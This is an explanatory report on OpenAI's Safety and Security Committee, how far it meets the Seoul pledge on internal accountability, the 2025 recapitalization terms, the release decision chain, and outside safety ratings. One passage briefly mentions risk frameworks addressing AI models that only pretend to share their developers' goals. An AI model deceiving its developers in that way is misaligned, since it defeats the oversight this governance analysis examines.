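# OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the Seoul pledge on internal accountability

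## What did OpenAI promise in Seoul, and what would count as keeping it?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is made up of board members of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They oversee safety and security work across the company and can halt the release of a new model. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024. Earlier that month, OpenAI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, eight voluntary promises about how companies will handle severe risks from their most capable AI systems. Commitment VI, on internal accountability, covers who is responsible for safety, under what rules, and with what resources. The SSC is the most visible thing OpenAI can point to in answer to that commitment.

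The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. Sixteen companies signed. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists OpenAI alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research nonprofit that works on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

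The commitments are not legally binding and carry no penalty. For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the government's press release but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

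The pledge had one deadline. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework, a document on how it manages severe risks, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This was not demanding for OpenAI, which had published one in December 2023. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. On signing day, OpenAI likewise described the commitments as in line with steps it had already taken. Because OpenAI was largely promising to continue what it said it was already doing, whether it followed through is more interesting than whether it had a framework.

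### The wording of Commitment VI

Companies make their main promises in Commitments I to V of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agree to assess the risks of their models before release and throughout the models' life, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and set out what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they must not develop or deploy the model. They also promise to keep investing in their ability to do this. The commitments cover only "frontier" systems, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

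In Commitment VI, companies promise to adhere to Commitments I to V, "including by" taking certain governance measures. Those measures are therefore a means of keeping the first five commitments. A company that released a model above its own threshold would be in breach even if it had an impressive set of committees. "Including" also implies that the listed measures may not be enough.

Companies must also develop "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and keep "continuously reviewing" them. Because the frameworks are "internal", a company can satisfy this part entirely with its own people. The governments did not define "framework", so a written policy, a committee or a reporting line might each qualify. They also did not set an interval for the reviews. Under the preamble, companies may change their approach as the science develops, but they must publicly explain any change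 and their reasons for it.

The sentence ends with "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so", but it is unclear what "to do so" refers to. If it means adhering to I to V, a company must provide enough resources for all its work on severe risks, including evaluation staff, computing power, security and time for testing. A narrower reading is that the phrase refers only to the governance frameworks, so a company would only have to give its oversight bodies enough support to function. The tests below use the broader reading, which is more natural and fits the rest of the sentence better.

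### Five tests

Taken apart in this way, the promise gives five things to check.

1. Governance frameworks exist. A public document would meet this test if it explained who advises on a dangerous model, who decides, and who can overrule the decision. It is the easiest of the five to pass and the least informative, because a policy can sit unused.

2. OpenAI reviews those frameworks continuously. Dated revisions with published reasons would be good evidence, as would reports by an oversight body on what it had examined and changed. Note that the wording does not constrain the direction of change. A company could review its framework every six months and loosen it each time, and it would still pass, provided that it explained itself and the result remained consistent with I to V.

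3. Roles and responsibilities are assigned. The evidence here would be named posts or bodies with defined powers, and some sign that people actually hold the posts. Long vacancies, or a body whose membership nobody outside can establish, would count against the company.

4. Resources are sufficient. Headcounts, budgets, the share of computing power that goes to safety work and the number of days allowed for testing before a launch would all bear on this, ideally over several years and set against the number of models released. Without such figures, outsiders have to fall back on indirect signs, such as tests that a company promised and did not run, or staff who complain of haste. These signs are hard to read. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, in mid-2024, and senior safety researchers left. That looks like a cut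 in resources, but a company can also move such work to other teams, and only internal figures would settle which it was.

5. OpenAI adheres to commitments I to V. This calls for a record release by release: what the evaluations found, how the results compared with the thresholds, which safeguards the company applied and who approved the launch. One well-documented release in breach of the thresholds would be strong evidence of failure. A long run of satisfactory safety reports is weaker evidence of success, because the company writes the reports.

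The commitments include no measure of "sufficient", such as a sum, a ratio or a comparison with other industries. They also don't specify who judges compliance. Governments did not reserve that role for themselves, so outside groups have taken it upon themselves. One is the Midas Project, a watchdog whose Seoul Tracker grades the signatories.

The commitments do not require a board committee, or any body independent of management. A company could assign every role in its framework to people who report to the chief executive and still comply with the letter of Commitment VI. METR compared three early company policies and found that all three already expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. The British press release summarised the pledge as one to ensure "accountable governance structures", which sounds stronger than the sentence the companies signed.

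A later pledge is worded more specifically. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. As Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it calls for an independent board-level committee to review internal progress reports on a company's controls. It has no enforcement mechanism either, but an outsider can at least ask whether the committee exists and is independent.

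The SSC therefore goes beyond what OpenAI promised in Seoul. If the committee were not independent enough, that would be a fair criticism of OpenAI's governance, but it would not by itself breach Commitment VI. Having the committee does not fulfill the whole commitment, however. Its existence is relevant mainly to whether OpenAI has frameworks and has assigned roles, and is relevant to adherence only to the extent that the committee acts.

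### How much can outsiders see?

Commitment VII obliges companies to be publicly transparent about how they implement I to VI, so OpenAI owes the public some account of its internal governance. But a company may withhold information that would increase risk, and sensitive commercial information if the harm from releasing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company itself weighs that harm against the benefit. It should still share more detail with "trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate".

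These exceptions affect some of the five tests more than others. A company has little commercial reason to hide that a framework exists or who sits on a committee, but it could probably defend keeping its safety budget, staffing and computing power private, since rivals could learn something from them. The resources test, already the vaguest, is therefore also the one on which a signatory can most easily stay silent. OpenAI may also have shown such figures to a government in confidence, and the public would have no way of knowing. Commitment VIII does not guarantee an outside check, because it requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their adherence, and a company could answer that they take no part.

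*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates accountability under the laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" because companies report on themselves and nobody outside verifies the reports. This seems right as a description of the Seoul text. The paper also notes that the 2024 departures from OpenAI triggered no accountability mechanism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published company frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague wording often makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. Because the pledge to adhere to these frameworks is also vague, companies have a lot of room to interpret what it requires.

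### What OpenAI had in place on signing day

OpenAI had already adopted its Preparedness Framework, then labelled a beta version, on 18 December 2023, before making the Seoul pledge (OpenAI, 2023). The framework covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. For each, OpenAI defined four levels, from low to critical, and explained why it set the thresholds where it did. For example, a model counted as "high" risk if it would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a known biological threat. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. These levels and limits correspond fairly closely to the thresholds and stopping rules in Commitments II to IV.

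Under the framework, a Preparedness team ran evaluations and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the board and company leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designated. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, judged the evidence and recommended what to do. Its chair passed each case to the leadership, which made the decision. The board received the documentation without having to ask for it, and could reverse a decision or order a different course. Changes to the framework went through the same steps.

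OpenAI's leadership appointed the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, in consultation with the board. The leadership could also make decisions without the group's participation, and OpenAI specified that the group had no ability to "filibuster". The group could therefore advise on a decision but not block it. The only check on the chief executive was the board's power to reverse decisions, if the board was willing to use it.

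On the day of the Seoul summit, OpenAI (2024) published a list of ten safety practices, the last of which summarised this arrangement. The Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations before deployment, company leadership makes the final decisions, and the board of directors oversees them. OpenAI did not mention a board committee on safety. Below the list, it conceded that it would need to strengthen its security and allow more time for safety testing before major launches.

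Of the things the five tests require, OpenAI already had a governance framework and assigned roles on 21 May 2024, at least on paper. It also had a procedure for revising the framework but had not had much time to use it. There was very little information about resources. The governance part of the framework created a dedicated team but gave no figure for its staff or budget, and the remark about testing time suggests that OpenAI thought the time it then allowed was too short for its next models.

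### OpenAI's own account of its compliance

On 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, OpenAI released *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a seven-page progress report on its promises from Bletchley and Seoul. It does not go through the eight commitments one by one. The passage closest to Commitment VI describes a "governance structure". In this structure, the Preparedness team forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, research teams work on safety and alignment, and platform safety teams write and enforce the usage policies. The Safety Advisory Group evaluates risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. The SSC oversees major model releases and has the authority to delay one until safety concerns are resolved.

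The committee was OpenAI's main addition since it signed the pledge, but it was a smaller change than it may appear, because the full board could already reverse a release decision under the 2023 framework. OpenAI added a specific group of directors with that job. This assigns roles better, since a power that belongs to a whole board can easily go unused.

On continuous review, OpenAI reported that it was revising its Preparedness Framework, drawing on a year of testing and expert feedback, and planned to publish the new version later in 2025. The version then in force was almost fourteen months old and still the beta. The report is some evidence that OpenAI was reviewing the framework, though it had not yet finished.

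The report gives more detail about outside testing, which bears on adherence to commitments I to V. OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research as partners in its risk assessments, and said that the American and British AI safety institutes had evaluated the capabilities of its o1-preview and o1 models. Government testers had therefore seen some of the evidence for themselves.

OpenAI gave no headcount for any of the teams, no budget, and no share of computing power. It mentioned "significant investments" in security but gave no sum. It also didn't say whether the monthly reports had reached the board, whether independent auditors had checked the evaluations at the intervals the Safety Advisory Group was supposed to set, or whether the company had held its yearly safety drill. The 2023 framework had promised all three, and OpenAI could easily have confirmed them without revealing secrets. It described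 the SSC's authority to delay a release but did not disclose how often the committee had met, which releases it had reviewed, or whether it had ever delayed one.

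## Who decides on safety at OpenAI, and what can the committee do?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 as an advisory group that included the chief executive and could not overrule the company's leadership on a release. It later gained the power to halt releases, which became part of a binding agreement only in October 2025.

### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, a week after the Seoul pledge. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had co-led the superalignment team, had left the company earlier that month. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five employees joined them: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, became a member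 in June when he joined the board.

Six of the committee's nine original members worked for OpenAI, and several of them ran the teams whose processes the committee had 90 days to review. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its membership made sense for a quick internal review, since the employees knew the processes best, but it was a weak check on management because management had the majority.

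OpenAI published the results on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), along with the committee's new membership. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Altman, Taylor and the employees were not on the new list. Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee would get regular reports on models already in use. It could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed its safety concerns, but OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", which left open whether it could delay a release on its own.

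OpenAI grouped the committee's recommendations under five headings and said it was adopting them:

1. Independent governance, meaning the changes to the committee itself.
2. Security. OpenAI would restrict the flow of information inside the company further and hire more people for round-the-clock security operations. It was also considering an industry body for sharing intelligence about threats.
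3. Transparency about safety work, building on the system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models.
4. Work with outside organisations, including more independent testing, research agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes, and a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory on using AI safely in laboratories.
5. A single safety and security framework with clear criteria for launching a model, which the SSC would approve.

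The new committee and the plan for a single framework affect who decides on safety. Much of the rest is worded too loosely to check. OpenAI would "look for more ways" to explain its work and "explore more opportunities" for independent testing, and a company could truthfully claim to have done both after almost any amount of effort.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The committee's legal powers resulted from a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a for-profit public benefit corporation run its business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have lost its say over safety. Because the nonprofit was a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings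 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California.

Under the Recapitalization of 28 October 2025, OpenAI Group PBC runs the business, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on conditions, not to object to the Recapitalization. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's conditions are in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

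Under paragraph 8, when the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, benefits all of humanity. The rule is demanding because directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests.

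The rule's limits are less clear. It covers everything that members of the SSC do in that role, and what the company's board does on safety and security issues. But the company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions", as Fortune (2026) pointed out in July. Cutting a month from a testing schedule, for example, concerns both safety and revenue, and a board that treated it as product planning could weigh both.

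Under paragraph 9, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, not of the company, and the two organisations must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice" before the Recapitalization.

Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would permit the release. The committee could hold back a model that had passed every test if its members thought the tests were poor. Its remit includes model development, but paragraph 11 refers to halting releases, so it is less certain that the committee could stop OpenAI from training a model.

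Paragraphs 10 and 14 concern the directors. The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The chair may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the safety information that the company's directors receive. Kolter was to be chair when the Recapitalization took effect. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Jennings obtained nearly identical terms for Delaware.

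### Who can enforce the terms

Until October 2025, the committee's powers rested on a board resolution and OpenAI's policies, which OpenAI could have changed. Several parties could now go to court over those powers. The mission-only rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation and binds its directors under Delaware corporate law. The approval right is contractual, so the nonprofit could enforce it against the company.

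The memorandum is an agreement between California's attorney general and the nonprofit. The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing. California could sue if, for example, OpenAI moved the committee to the company or put its chair on the company's board. The memorandum does not give employees, users or the public the right to do so.

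In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". That remark appears in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three people from advocacy groups. They opposed the restructuring but called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, largely because of the safety terms.

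Neither attorney general obtained the power to halt a model. Paragraph 11 allows the committee to do so but does not require it to, so an attorney general who thought a release dangerous would probably have to argue that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties by allowing it. Not For Private Gain considers such a breach possible in principle, for instance if commercial reasons kept the committee from acting. It would be hard to prove without a record of the committee's reasoning. The group asked the attorneys general to require such a record for important decisions, but the memorandum does not include that requirement.

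The nonprofit must give California advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but it does not need the state's permission. Removing the power to halt a release would still seem to break the agreement, since paragraph 11 provides that the committee "will continue to have" it. The memorandum requires the company's senior staff to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but it does not require this of the SSC.

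### One model's path to release

OpenAI makes most decisions about a model well before the committee needs to use any of these powers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated 15 April 2025, sets out the steps, and Appendix B lists who makes the decisions. The framework uses two thresholds in place of the four risk levels of 2023. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of risk.

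Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help someone with basic scientific training create a known biological threat, an ability that would count as High. Before release, staff run automated tests that approximate that ability and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study.

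If the group concludes that the model is High, a Safeguards Report is also required. The report sets out each way the harm could come about, the safeguards against it, evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards, or it can ask for more evidence. It also considers what comparable models from other companies already make possible.

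The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate), which makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. As in 2023, the advisory group cannot block a release. Its members now serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that the framework does not guarantee any risk-reduction practices.

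Appendix B gives the SSC a modest role. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from leadership, but only "the Board" may reverse a decision. No step in the appendix requires OpenAI to wait for the committee before launching a model, so on this text alone, the model could be on sale before the committee had looked at it.

This does not fit well with the California memorandum, in which the committee has an approval right and can halt a release itself. One explanation is that the committee already approved major launches in practice and Appendix B understates its role. Another is that the "effective approval right" is only a chance to object after a briefing. The contract between the nonprofit and the company might settle this, but OpenAI has to give it only to the attorney general and does not have to publish it. In its September 2026 update,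 Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that the committee "supposedly" has the approval right.

The committee's role in changing the framework is also unclear. In September 2024 OpenAI said the SSC would approve its integrated safety framework. Under Appendix B, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides on them, with the same oversight as for a release. If that is the framework OpenAI meant in 2024, the written procedure no longer includes the committee's approval.

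The published chain may be incomplete or out of date. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, which does not appear in Appendix B. All three writers had worked on safety at OpenAI until it dismissed them in 2026. The status of the staff who do the testing is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

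OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, and it released version 2 with a log of changes and reasons. Among other changes, it moved persuasion out of the framework and gave safety drills a lower priority. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company still wrote that it "will" make that update. Two weeks later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had described new safeguards in the meantime, so it was clearly revising its practices, but it had not published the updated framework.

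### What the 2026 governance framework adds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI handles the most severe risks. The new framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe, while the Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory.

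The document is more specific about legal responsibility. OpenAI OpCo LLC must comply with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the European code, and its board oversees risk for European purposes. OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for everything else about who decides on a release.

OpenAI must assess the governance framework at least every 12 months. This sets a minimum frequency for the "continuously reviewing" in the Seoul pledge, at least for this document. OpenAI's legal department decides which updates are necessary and manages them. Staff present material updates to the SSC and the Irish company's board "for oversight", but the text does not require the SSC's approval. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

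### How independent is the committee?

OpenAI has called the SSC independent since September 2024. That description is reasonable if it means independent of management, because the members OpenAI named then included no executives or other employees. Independence from the company's board is harder to establish. Not For Private Gain noted that when the Recapitalization took effect, the nonprofit and the company had the same directors except for Kolter. Every other SSC member must therefore also have been a director of the company, sharing responsibility for the decisions the committee oversaw.

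The critics worry that even conscientious people would struggle to keep the two roles apart. Shareholders can add to the pressure because they can remove up to a third of the company's board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. A committee member who blocked a lucrative release could lose their seat on the company's board this way, but not their seat on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit's 26% stake makes such a vote harder to win.

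The agreements partly address possible conflicts between directors' roles on the two boards. The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, and directors who sit on both must take yearly training on their duties to each. The mission-only rule is probably the better protection, because it gives directors the same duty on both boards in safety matters, which in principle removes the conflict.

That protection still depends on directors recognising that a matter concerns safety and applying the rule honestly. The training arrangements are also a little odd, because the company's own chief compliance officer provides the training, together with outside lawyers. A lawyer at OpenAI OpCo, the operating business, signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf.

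OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was joining its board and the SSC, and would observe the company's board without a vote. This makes him the second director without a company seat, which seems to meet the Delaware condition. Under the California wording, one "current" director will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means already in office in October 2025, Christiano's appointment would not be enough.

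Separating the boards would not remove every financial incentive. The nonprofit held a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and it is due more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The concern seems fair, although the mission-only rule should stop the committee from considering the nonprofit's finances, and the nonprofit would also suffer if a dangerous release damaged the company.

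The committee also depends on the company for most of what it knows. Its members are part-time directors overseeing thousands of employees, and in 2025 the critics urged the nonprofit to give them full-time staff and outside experts. Under the California memorandum, the nonprofit can get reasonable services, technology and staff time from the company for free, and the nonprofit's board decides what it needs if the two disagree. The nonprofit could use this arrangement to give the committee resources.

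The full terms of the committee's authority are in a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the new committee. The consent was not public when Not For Private Gain called for its release in November 2025. The California memorandum quotes one clause, on overseeing safety processes. Without the rest, outsiders cannot tell whether a major release needs the committee's prior approval, or whether the full board, most of whose members also sat on the company's board, can overrule the committee.

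## How have outside assessors rated OpenAI's safety governance?

Outside groups that grade AI developers on safety usually rank OpenAI first or second, though most of its scores are mediocre. The ratings are limited evidence about the SSC because the assessors work mostly from published documents.

### The Seoul Tracker

The Midas Project released its Seoul Tracker in February 2025, when the deadline for publishing safety frameworks arrived. The tracker gives each of the sixteen original signatories a letter grade based on what the group calls the "five key components" of the pledge. The group summarises the pledge as a promise to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies. That summary fits Commitments I to V better than Commitment VI, and the group announced no finding about internal accountability at OpenAI or any other company.

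The Midas Project (2025) gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and an F to six companies. Ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the Seoul commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), divides those ten into four that partially complied and six that fell short. The other six fully met the commitments but none got an A, so the Midas Project was evidently grading quality as well as compliance.

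The announcement doesn't give OpenAI's grade, so it shows only that the grade was B- or lower. Ten companies failed a component, but the group named only Meta, xAI and Mistral. It called every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's, but credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific serious risks, such as biological weapons and models that only pretend to share their developers' goals.

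Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, advised readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take" on the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. The Midas Project also campaigns on OpenAI. It compiled *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of concerns about the company's governance and leadership, and helped organise an open letter about the restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed. The group is not a disinterested judge, though that doesn't make its grades wrong. The February 2025 grades also predate version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

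### SaferAI's scores for the written framework

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, examined governance much more closely. They sorted their 65 criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "may consider". The criteria, which the researchers describe as an aspirational benchmark, come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their practices, so a score of 33% is not a failing grade as it would be on a school exam.

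That was OpenAI's overall score, one point behind Anthropic and well above the median of 18%. On governance it scored 35%, behind Anthropic (49%) and the Emirati company G42 (38%). The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Elsewhere the paper gives 39% for OpenAI and 42% for G42, figures perhaps left over from an earlier round of scoring, but the order is the same.

OpenAI's governance score averages some very high marks with several zeros:

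| What the researchers looked for | OpenAI's score | What they found in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| A committee that advises on risk | 90% | The Safety Advisory Group |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% | The SSC |
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model | 75% | Clear criteria and decision-makers |
| Risk reports to senior management and the board | 75% | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
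| People who can challenge management | 50% | The Safety Advisory Group, though leadership can decide without it |
| External audit | 50% | Outside checks of security and safeguards, but not of adherence to the framework |
| A culture in which staff can speak up | 25% | A whistleblowing policy, but no promise against retaliation |
| A risk committee within management | 0% | None |
| An executive risk officer | 0% | None |
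| A central risk department | 0% | None |
| Internal audit | 0% | None |

OpenAI did best on advisory and oversight bodies and worst on permanent internal roles that would check management. These roles matter for the SSC because internal auditors could tell it whether employees follow the procedures. The researchers scored only the text of the framework, so OpenAI may have auditors it does not mention there.

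The 90% for the board committee reflects whether a framework provides for such a committee, not whether the arrangement is well designed or whether the committee has ever met or blocked a release. The researchers relied on the modest role that the Preparedness Framework gives the SSC, not on the stronger powers in the California memorandum, which was outside the study's scope.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company with the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% on governance. OpenAI falls 40 points short of this benchmark on governance, but no more than 16 points short in any other dimension. The researchers suggest that good governance provisions exist but companies have not adopted them, whereas good methods of analysing frontier AI risks may not exist yet. This seems plausible, since banks have long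 had risk officers and internal auditors. If so, OpenAI's zeros on governance are harder to excuse than its low scores on measuring new kinds of risk.

One reason for caution is that a company can make ambitious promises more easily when its models are not very dangerous. Companies outside the five leading developers earned the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria, and the researchers acknowledge that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

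The governance criteria do not measure staff numbers, budgets or computing power. A company could do well on them while giving its safety teams too few resources, so the study does not help settle whether OpenAI provides the "sufficient resources" that Commitment VI requires.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, assesses more than companies' written frameworks. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, it collected public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed companies, with OpenAI among those that responded. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas. OpenAI came second to Anthropic with 2.28 points, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Its overall grade is a C in the results table but a C+ at one point in the text.

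OpenAI also got a C for governance and accountability, compared with a B for Anthropic and a C- for Google DeepMind. This grade is less relevant to Commitment VI than its name suggests, because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing: how open a company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. The fourth is whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, which is where the October 2025 agreements would count. Panelists chose their own weights, and the institute publishes only the average, so readers can't tell how much the agreements helped OpenAI's grade.

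The C+ for safety frameworks is more relevant here because one of its four indicators covers clear ownership of risks and independent oversight. Panelists objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, and the institute's first recommendation to the company is to end this. The change would give a staff body a veto before a case reached the SSC. The panel did its own grading, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for this area. Where the panel agrees with Stelling and colleagues, the agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

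One panelist thought OpenAI had rolled back its commitments. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The 2023 version set a flat limit on deployment. Stelling and colleagues also point out that the 2025 version dropped a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk. OpenAI did review its framework, as Commitment VI requires, but these changes make it harder to hold the company to the first five commitments. Outsiders can't easily show that OpenAI broke a requirement if the company may change that requirement in response to a competitor.

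OpenAI's governance grade has shown no clear trend. It was a C- in the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a C+ in the December 2025 edition, and a C in July 2026. Because the panel is small and has no fixed weights, changes of this size could reflect differences in judgment, rather than a rise caused by the October 2025 agreements and a fall caused by something in early 2026.

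The Future of Life Institute also tracks the Seoul pledge itself. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) gives OpenAI the label "implementation in progress", eighteen months after the company signed. Anthropic and xAI have the better label "substantially implemented", but Anthropic's rests on its own answer to the survey, and xAI's appears to as well. A month later, the institute's panel gave xAI a D for governance. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results its framework promised. Labels based on companies' own reports are therefore not a good basis for ranking OpenAI below xAI.

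### Why the scores differ

OpenAI's best result, 83%, is for the earlier voluntary commitments that it and other companies made to the White House in 2023. Researchers scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments, using evidence up to the end of 2024, and OpenAI came first. This is consistent with its 33% from SaferAI because the assessments measured different things. Companies earned credit on the White House commitments by publishing evidence that they had done what they promised, while Stelling and colleagues compared the promises themselves with the standards of much older industries.

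Assessors have rated OpenAI differently on whistleblowing depending on the evidence they examined, and their judgments could all be right. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25% for its speak-up culture because the Preparedness Framework contains no promise against retaliation. The Future of Life Institute looked at other documents too, and credited OpenAI as one of only two companies in its index that publish a whistleblowing policy. But its panelists found that OpenAI's conduct did not match the policy, citing the alleged firing of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister.

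The choice of method can also change a company's rank. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta makes more explicit promises, whereas the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. OpenAI's position near the top is more stable. But a high rank does not show that a company has met Commitment VI, because a company can rank second in an industry where no company has adequate governance.

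The ratings also cover different periods, and most of them predate OpenAI's current arrangements:

| Rating | What it mainly scores | OpenAI's result | Covers the October 2025 agreements? | Covers the May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments study | Public disclosure, to the end of 2024 | 83% | No | No |
| Seoul Tracker, February 2025 | Written policies, with some evidence of implementation | B- or lower | No | No |
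| Stelling and colleagues | The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | 33% overall, 35% on governance | No, outside its scope | No |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Policies, disclosure and conduct, to 3 June 2026 | C overall, C on governance | Yes | Perhaps |

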